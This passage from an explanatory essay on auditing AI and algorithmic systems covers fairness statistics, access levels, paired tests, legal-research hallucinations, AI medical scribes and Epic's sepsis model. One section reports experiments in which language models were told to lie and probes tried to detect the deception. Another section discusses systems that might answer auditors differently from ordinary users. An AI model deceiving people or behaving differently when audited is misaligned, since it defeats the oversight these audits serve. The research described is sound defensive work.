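Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 100 women and 100 men, the standard error is √(0.6/40 + 0.5/50) = √0.025 ≈ 0.158. The auditor adds 1.96 standard errors to ln 0.8 (about −0.223), subtracts the same amount from it, and exponentiates both results to turn them back into ratios. These are the ends of a 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio in about 95% of such samples.

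| People in each group | Observed ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.78 to 0.83 |

With 100 people per group, the true ratio might be far below 0.8, or women might have a slight advantage. The same data would require an auditor who presumed compliance to pass the tool and one who presumed non-compliance to fail it. With 1,000 per group, the auditor can be confident that the tool recommends women less often, but still can't tell whether it breaks the four-fifths rule. Even 10,000 per group would not settle that, because the observed ratio is exactly 0.8. The interval is therefore more informative than a pass or fail. It narrows slowly, since cutting the standard error to a tenth takes 100 times as many people.

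Published hiring audits sometimes rely on small samples. If the true selection rates were 40% and 50%, an auditor with 100 people per group would have about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 390 people per group.

Applying the 0.8 cut-off with no significance test creates the opposite problem, because it can flag fair tools. If a tool recommends half of all women and half of all men, then in samples of 100 per group, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about one time in nine. Greenberg showed in 1979 that blind use of the rule tends to push the false alarm rate above 5% without dramatically reducing misses, according to *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023), a review of the legal and statistical literature. The review recommends the logarithmic method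 for samples of about 50 or fewer and a calculation on the ratio itself for larger ones, though the two generally give similar results.

The text of the four-fifths rule makes some allowance for chance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, planned to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines that contain the rule. The National Law Review reported in 2026 that the agency's agenda projected final action in November.

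Practical significance matters because a very large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. The result also depends on whether the auditor compares selection rates or rejection rates. If a hiring tool recommends 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio of selection rates is 0.8, which is exactly at the threshold in a hiring case. The rejection rates are 60% and 50%, a ratio of 1.2. US housing cases usually compare rejection rates, with 1.25 as the rule of thumb for discrimination, so the same numbers would fall short of the threshold in a housing case.

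*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of data from the vendor pymetrics, counts adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. The vendor's recommendations affect many jobs at many employers, so the study tests each position separately. If the data were pooled, a tool that favoured men for some jobs and women for others could look fair. But splitting the data leaves fewer people in each test and requires many more tests. If an auditor ran 34 independent tests on a fair system, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be more than 80%.

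Auditors can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence from each test. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for discrimination by AI agents, includes 34 such comparisons, and only one produced an impact ratio below 0.8. In that comparison, a hiring task, Anthropic's Sonnet model selected 50.0% of applicants with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. A related test on the same applicants remained statistically significant after correction. But the applicants were based on 24 invented profiles that the researchers picked deliberately, so the result cannot establish how a deployed hiring system treats real people.

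### When the event is rare

An auditor checking predictions faces a further difficulty if the predicted event hardly ever happens. Imagine a system that screens 100,000 people for a condition that 300 of them have. It flags 5% of the people and detects 75% of the real cases:

| | Real case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 225 | 4,775 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 94,925 | 95,000 |
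| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only 225 of the 5,000 flagged people have the condition, a precision of 4.5%. As with the retailer's tool, accuracy is misleading. The system classifies 95.15% of people correctly, but a system that flagged nobody would classify 99.7% correctly.

A system with low precision can still be useful. A flagged person is 15 times as likely as the average person to have the condition, so the system might be a sensible way to decide who gets a cheap blood test. The same figures would be alarming if the system flagged people for benefit fraud and a flag stopped their payments, because 4,775 innocent people would lose their income.

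A seller can also make precision look much better by testing the system on a group in which the condition is unrealistically common. If half the people in the test set had the condition, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of 94%. Auditors should therefore ask what share of the test set had the condition, and recalculate precision for the population on which the customer will use the system.

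Rarity also makes the detection rate hard to measure. A random sample of 1,000 people would contain about three real cases, too few to estimate the rate. To estimate a detection rate of 75% to within five percentage points, an auditor needs about 290 real cases, nearly all of those in the population of 100,000. Auditors can instead sample real cases and non-cases separately, measure the error rate in each group, and combine the two rates using the true prevalence. This works only if someone has already identified the real cases without relying on the system's own flags.

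The AUC measures only ranking, so it stays the same whether the population contains 300 real cases or 30,000, as long as the kinds of cases and non-cases stay similar. That makes it useful for comparing two systems, but a model with an AUC of 0.94, the figure for one child-welfare model, can still have very low precision if the event is rare enough.

The AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold in use. If the hospital that used Laura had raised alarms at a 50% risk of death instead of about 7%, the AUC would have been the same, but staff would have seen far fewer alarms and missed more deaths. An auditor should therefore report the detection rate and precision at the customer's actual threshold alongside the AUC.

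### Three simulated audits

More data can reduce sampling error, but it's less obvious how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. Goyal and colleagues investigated this by simulating three audits. In each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and the probe's size, which they used as a measure of computing power.

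At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the scores or probabilities behind that output. Further levels added the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with those nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues ran each combination of resources 64 times.

The fairness audit used 1,650 small classifiers trained on synthetic data, some rewarded for treating two groups differently and others penalised for it. The probe estimated the gap between the two groups' average predictions, which can range from 0 to 1, using 4 to 100 queries. For reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and greater access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

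Access made little difference because the fairness gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor can already see. The finding about computing power may not apply to ordinary fairness audits. A neural network needs many parameters to learn to estimate the gap, but an auditor can do so on a laptop by subtracting one group's average from the other's.

The second simulation tested whether a probe could detect manipulated answers. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and mixed their real answers with answers that did not belong to the query. A probe given only yes-or-no outputs had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the one nearest the input another 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing.

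Those gains raise the average AUC to only about 0.69, although the average includes probes with very little data. Detecting manipulation therefore required access, but the probe's results were often uncertain even with it. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

Goyal and colleagues used four language models in the lie-detection audit, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The models judged whether statements were true or false after being told either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

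Access to one hidden layer was enough here. The layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the AUC was 0.98. The benefit of access varied by model, because the text alone gave an AUC of 0.91 for Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral.

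But these probes performed much worse on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. With all the data and access available, average AUC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds. The probes for two of the models did no better than chance on one kind. More training data often made results slightly worse, and more access did too for some lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to lie. An auditor looking for unprompted deception could not rely on such a detector, even if it had done well in testing.

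Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could sometimes substitute one resource for another, for example by agreeing on more queries if the company refuses to reveal a model's internals. They recommend that regulators specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. Their experiments support setting these requirements task by task, but the exact amounts of one resource needed to replace another may not carry over to real audits. Two of the simulations used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the trade-off charts show the best of the 64 runs for each combination.

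### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have much deeper access than they usually get, partly because black-box tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. If an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 randomly chosen queries and sees no harmful answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. A chatbot with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time, and at a million queries a day it would give about 1,000 harmful answers daily. The auditor would know even less about queries from people deliberately trying to cause harm, because a random sample of ordinary use doesn't represent them.

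With white-box access, the auditor can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) to check for harmful abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. A black-box auditor can only compare the answers it gives conservatives with those it gives liberals. A white-box auditor can also test whether a user's politics can be worked out from the model's internal data. If they can't, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers in this way.

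Auditors can also use information from outside the model. They can check training data for abusive material or copyrighted work, and use records of the developer's own tests to look for problems those tests missed. To protect trade secrets, companies could let auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, or have them work in secure rooms on site, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.

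Cen and Alur are more willing to rely on black-box tests. In an earlier draft of their paper, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, they called black-box access "often sufficient", though the published version is more cautious. They still think full access to a developer's training process is often unnecessary, partly because regulators cannot design a separate audit for every company's methods.

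Casper and colleagues recommend more access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny. Goyal and colleagues' results support this for detecting manipulation, where outputs alone were useless, but they also found that extra access barely improved fairness estimates and sometimes made lie detection worse. However, they applied probes only to hidden layers. They did not test fine-tuning, searches for rare failures, or access to training data and documents, which are central to Casper and colleagues' case. Goyal and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that a fairness audit can do without access to hidden layers, but weak evidence about how much access an auditor needs to rule out dangerous behaviour.

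Auditors seldom get to choose their level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations, and Vadlamani and colleagues report that competition is making AI companies more secretive about their data and designs. Some developers do publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders examine those models without asking permission.

### Checking that the audited system is the one in use

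According to Cen and Alur, black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice, but this holds only if auditors and ordinary users are dealing with the same system. An auditee may answer auditors differently, and Cen and Alur list manipulation as a concern that auditors may have to address. An auditor could then do every calculation correctly and still reach a conclusion that doesn't apply to the system ordinary users get.

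An auditor can collect answers from users and compare them with the answers it receives to the same questions. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, but 5% of users' answers differ from the auditor's, comparing 60 randomly chosen answers gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. The comparison is harder for chatbots, which may vary their wording each time, and for services that personalise their results. The auditor then has to repeat each question and judge whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. A difference may also have an innocent cause, such as a software update between the users' queries and the auditor's.

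Cryptography offers a more direct way to check that auditors and users get the same model. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights that would almost certainly change if the weights did. With each answer, the developer then includes a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it, without revealing the weights. If users' answers carry proofs tied to the same commitment as the auditor's, both must have come from the same model. Producing the proofs takes far more computing than producing the answers. The proofs also cover only the parts of the system included in the calculation, so a separate filter that blocks or rewrites answers could still differ between auditors and users.

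Auditors may also need to check statistics that a developer reports about its own model. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which the developer runs the model on a large sample, and the auditor verifies the result by running the model on a small part of that sample. Detecting a discrepancy of one percentage point instead of ten requires a sample about 100 times as large, but only about ten times as many runs by the auditor. If the parties choose the sample publicly, later auditors can reuse the developer's work. The method checks claims about a particular model, so the auditor still needs separate evidence that customers are using that model.

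An outsider can avoid much of this trouble by testing the public product through an ordinary account, as long as the company cannot tell that the account belongs to an auditor.

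## Controlled tests of commercial systems from the outside

An outside auditor with an ordinary account can run a controlled experiment on a commercial product by submitting two inputs that differ in one respect and comparing the outputs. If nothing else changed, the difference between the inputs must have caused any difference between the outputs. The housing tests of the 1960s worked on the same principle.

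The auditor chooses what to change based on the question. To look for racial bias in a hiring tool, an auditor can submit the same CV under two names. To check whether the tool is reliable, the auditor changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the file format. For a website that personalises its content, the auditor creates fake accounts that differ in one setting. For software that processes spoken conversations, the auditor uses actors or recordings so that every product receives the same words.

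In 2015, Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta tested Google's advertising with automated browsers. They set the gender to "male" in half of the browsers and "female" in the other half, then had all of them visit the same job sites. Google showed the male group an advertisement for help in finding highly paid executive jobs 1,852 times, and the female group 318 times. The gender setting caused the gap, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the advertiser, Google's software or competing advertisers were responsible.

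An auditor can also plant mistakes and check whether the system repeats them. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation, on staged medical visits in which an interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. One scribe repeated 11 of the errors in its notes, and the other repeated 12. They repeated 8 and 10 of the ten errors made in interpreting the patient's speech, but only 3 and 2 of the ten made in interpreting the clinician's.

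Many products give varying answers to the same input, so an auditor has to allow for chance. In an invented example, an auditor submits 200 CVs to a screening tool, each under a typically white name and again under a typically Black one. The tool advances both versions of 90 CVs, neither version of 80, only the white-named version of 20, and only the Black-named version of 10. If names made no difference, those last 30 CVs would tend to split evenly. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would still happen by chance about 10% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of bias. If the auditor had instead compared 200 white applicants with 200 unrelated Black applicants, the same selection rates (55% and 50%) would have been even weaker evidence, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 32% of the time.

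### Gender Shades and the cause of errors

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and sorted them by gender and skin tone. Microsoft's product misclassified about 6% of the faces overall, Face++'s about 10% and IBM's about 12%. But the error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, while no product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. IBM responded by testing a newer version, and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women.

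*Gender Shades* showed that the products failed some groups far more often than others. It could not show which facial feature caused the errors, because the photographs were of different people. Researchers at IBM later ran a test closer to the paired design, digitally changing the skin tone in a photograph and leaving the rest of the face alone. They concluded that skin tone was not causing the errors, and that differences in the shape of lips, eyes and cheeks probably were. IBM had an interest in the answer. The finding doesn't excuse the products, which still failed darker-skinned women, but it affects the remedy, since correcting for brightness would not have helped.

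Later tests found gaps in other kinds of face analysis. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that match photographs of the same person. False matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, though some algorithms had much smaller gaps.

Buyers may still accept thin evidence of how well a system works for different groups. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the province bought a face-matching service to verify the identity of people using government websites. The vendor had tested it on 214 people, a group it called "too small" in its own report, and the responsible ministry did not challenge the result. If 21 of those people belonged to one ethnic group and the service recognised all of them, the true failure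 rate for that group could still be as high as 13%. The ministry says it has since adopted testing with diverse users and lets people verify their identity in person instead.

### Personality scores that depend on the file format

Humantic AI and Crystal sold software that inferred a job applicant's personality from a CV or LinkedIn profile. This claim is difficult to test directly because nobody has an undisputed measure of an applicant's true personality. In 2022, Alene Rhea and colleagues, including Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, instead tested whether the scores stayed stable when they varied the file format, whether the CV included a LinkedIn address, and when they submitted the CV.

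Crystal often gave the same CV different personality scores depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. File format has no bearing on an applicant's personality, so at least one of the two scores had to be wrong. Humantic AI linked CVs to other data about the applicant, often incorrectly, and the links persisted from one submission to the next. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was stable enough to be a valid test of personality.

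Failing a stability test can rule a product out, but passing one does not show that the product works. Software that gave every applicant the same score would be perfectly stable and useless. Fairness between groups does not guarantee stability either, so a tool whose scores changed with the file format could still pass New York City's bias audit.

### Identical CVs with different names

Researchers have run the paired-CV test on language models with far more CVs than they could send by post. In a 2025 study in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs to which they had randomly assigned names associated with different races and genders. The models gave women higher scores than men with the same qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cut-off, these differences would have changed an applicant's chance of being hired by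 about one to three percentage points.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks made the task more realistic in another 2025 study. With a simple prompt, telling the models not to discriminate removed the bias. The bias came back when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and the models consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

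The two studies' results match for women but conflict for Black men. *AgentFairBench* also found one hiring task in which a model favoured Black women over white men. Both 2025 studies randomised or swapped the names, so their results show that the names affected the models' decisions. The conflicting results for race suggest that the size and direction of the effect depend on the model and the instructions, so an employer can't assume somebody else's test applies to its own set-up.

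I would give more weight to Karvonen and Marks's design than to the larger sample, because a deployed tool runs with the kind of detail they added.

Neither study tested a finished hiring product, which may add its own filters and scoring rules to the model. Developers have since replaced the tested models with newer versions.

### Legal research tools sold as free of invented citations

Lawyers have faced court sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. As a safer alternative, legal publishers offered tools that search a legal database and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

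Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked three of these tools the same 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam materials, and 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong.

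An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. For example, a tool might correctly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no sources for its main points.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
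|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points for a rate of 17% and six or seven for a rate of 33%. Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because it often failed to give a complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated (17 out of every 37), compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, which left more room for mistakes.

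All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. This suggests searching a database helps, but the products may also have differed from GPT-4 in their instructions and underlying models.

Many of the errors were hard to spot. Westlaw's tool described several rulings as the opposite of what the judges had decided. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge. LexisNexis could still defend its slogan in a narrow sense, because the link led to a real document. After the test, the company released a new version and said that its promise was "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations.

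Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study by Magesh and colleagues covered only the company's other tool. The company provided access after they released those results. It said that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask.

The two figures could both be correct, because an error rate depends on the mix of questions, and nobody outside the company knows what its customers ask. But trick questions do not explain the poor results, since the tools were more accurate on the false-premise questions than on those closest to lawyers' everyday research. Grading was a smaller source of doubt. A fourth evaluator independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

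The study had no human baseline. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, supplied one in October 2025, when it gave about 200 research questions to lawyers, ChatGPT and three newer legal products. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters had a product in that comparison, so the results don't show whether their tools have improved since 2024.

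### Twenty medical scribes and two recordings

Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 vendors to sell AI scribes to doctors and other health workers. Before approving them, it gave each vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario read the evaluators' comments and published a summary in May 2026.

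All 20 scribes made at least one kind of error:

- Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording, and six of them did so in both.

Every vendor worked from the same recordings, so the differences in their results can't be due to some having easier patients. But two recordings are far too few to estimate any scribe's error rate. Twelve of 20 scribes got a drug wrong, but this does not mean that 60% of notes contain a wrong drug, because one indistinctly spoken name could have caused many of the errors.

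The vendors also produced the notes themselves, offline. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but nobody watched, so a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. Doing so would have made its scribe look better than it was, so the remaining errors are hard to attribute to bad luck.

Supply Ontario knew about the errors when it approved the vendors, but accuracy counted for little in its scoring:

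| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note formats and languages | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

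A vendor needed 371 of the 530 points, and no criterion had a minimum score. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have earned 407 points. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's call to give these criteria more weight, arguing that its mandatory requirements already covered them. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, to require the results of bias tests and to consider live demonstrations.

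Two Ontario doctors who use scribes, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' own claims is more concerning than the errors. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no independent security report or certificate. Journalists later found that one approved vendor had used testimonials from doctors who did not exist.

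### Were the products out of date?

Will Falk, a health consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, and that better systems had since appeared. The approved list took effect in April 2025. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting the auditor general addressed took the findings to cover tools in use through the summer of 2025. Falk is right that the results may not describe the products on sale a year later.

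Newer products still make similar errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026. A strict review confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. One scribe recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient although the answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Two described physical examinations that could not have taken place because the consultations were by telephone.

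Some of these errors might be rarer in a clinic, where a scribe may have access to the patient's record. None of the three scribes had that access in this test. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

The researchers then ran a controlled test of their own review method, which relied on AI models. They kept the notes, the suspected errors and the reviewing model the same, and changed only the instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in the sample contained an error. A scribe's error rate therefore means little without the reviewers' instructions.

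Clinicians checked some of the results. A doctor among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But their samples also included 13 suspected errors that the strict review had rejected, and the clinicians accepted all 13. Either the review was too strict or clinicians tend to accept whatever errors they are shown. The lead author's address is at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI and may benefit from doubts about scribes. The researchers did publish their prompts and findings for others to check.

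The US Veterans Health Administration compared notes written by 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that both groups worked from recordings of five simulated visits, and that 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians scored higher in all five cases. For a patient with back pain, they averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner. Neither account gives the date of the AI notes, so the study is better evidence about the gap between AI scribes and clinicians than about recent progress.

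Ratings of overall quality can also hide specific errors. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reviewers rated the notes of all six products good or excellent, although every product left something out.

The later studies don't show how much scribes have improved since Ontario's test, because they used different consultations and standards. Supply Ontario could measure this cheaply by playing the same two recordings to the current versions, this time with its own staff operating the software.

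### Do doctors catch the errors?

Falk also objected that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". Ontario's doctors had guidelines telling them to check the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

*For the Record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But AI scribes also summarise, so they can leave out something important and still produce a fluent note. A doctor who is looking for mistakes may not notice what is missing.

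Omissions are a common error in AI scribes' notes. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, medical residents read 11 scripts aloud to two commercial scribes and checked the 44 resulting notes. Fox and colleagues reported that omissions made up 54% of one product's errors and 83% of the other's.

A simulation of a related task gives more reason for doubt. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. They were reviewing replies to messages, however, rather than notes of visits they had just conducted, which they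 might remember better.

Surveys suggest that people vary widely in how much they check and correct AI-written documents. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that, of 141 British GPs who used AI scribes, 41% corrected nearly all their notes and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 staff at a Romanian hospital who regularly used AI, mostly ChatGPT, to draft documents. They said they checked an average of 70% of the documents line by line, and those who trusted the AI more checked less. Self-reports probably overstate how carefully people check.

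Multiplying the 31% of faulty notes by the share of errors that doctors miss wouldn't reliably estimate how many faulty notes reach patients' records. The 31% depends on the review standard and the consultations chosen, and the share of missed errors comes from a different task. A controlled test can establish that a scribe invents examinations under known conditions, but not how often that happens in ordinary clinics, because the auditor chooses the conversations used in the test.

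Records from real use have the opposite weakness. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) draws on 50,123 patient visits with 470 doctors, but only 55 of the doctors left written feedback, covering 467 visits. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of those 356, but the rated notes may not have been typical, and the doctors could report only the errors they noticed.

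The uncertainty matters because of the number of patients involved. A national Canadian programme that paid for scribes had supported more than 11.5 million visits by June 2026, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. If one in 1,000 of those visits left a serious error in the patient's record, there would be more than 11,500 such errors. In an independent evaluation, about 90% of clinicians rated their scribe as valuable, and about 80% reported much less mental strain.

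Taylor Anderson, a doctor who has tested five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no research had examined the edited notes that go into patients' charts. The auditor general wants the software to make doctors confirm that they have reviewed each note, but this would show only that they had clicked a button. To measure what doctors miss, an auditor would need the recording, the draft and the signed note for a random sample of real visits.

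## Comparing predictions with what happened

Hospitals and police forces already keep many of the records an auditor needs to check a system in daily use. A hospital stores each patient's risk score and eventual diagnosis, and a police force logs each automated alert and what officers found when they arrived. An auditor can link each prediction to its outcome and fill in the table of 1,000 cases for the people and places the system dealt with, instead of inputs chosen for a test.

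The auditor starts with the predictions as the system issued them, each with its date and time. The outcomes should come from a separate record, such as laboratory results or crime reports. The auditor then writes a rule for matching predictions to outcomes. For a crime forecast, the rule has to set how close in place and time a burglary must be for the forecast to count as correct. After removing cases that would make the comparison unfair, the auditor can calculate the detection rate, precision and AUC.

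Auditors seldom need the vendor's permission to compare predictions with what happened, because the customers hold the records. Vendors and auditors argue about what counts as the predicted event, when it began and who decides whether it happened, but seldom about the arithmetic.

### Epic's sepsis model, first version

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

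In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. About 2,540 of the admissions involved sepsis. At the threshold the researchers tested, the model raised alerts in about 6,900 admissions, only about 840 of which involved sepsis. It therefore missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false.

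Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap in AUC to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor had already diagnosed. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

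Singh added that Epic had used a different definition and that its analysis wasn't wrong. But the lower figure is more useful to a buyer, because a hospital doesn't need software to point out patients its doctors are already treating.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, and a higher threshold would have missed even more patients.

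Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is about 7% of the sepsis cases, with some 38 alerts for every such patient identified. A hospital with enough nurses to check every alert might accept that ratio.

Later evaluations mostly agreed with the Michigan result. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined independent studies of Epic's prediction tools and compared them with the company's figures:

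| Epic tool | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in independent studies | Range across sites and patient groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration tool held up, but its other figures were too high, some slightly and some by a lot. Some of the lowest results come from unusual groups, such as patients taking intravenous antibiotics at home. But the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single study, so even an accurate average would have been a poor guide to how well the model worked at any one of them. The introduction to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction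 Model of Sepsis* gives a wider range for the model across published studies, from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

### The second version in use

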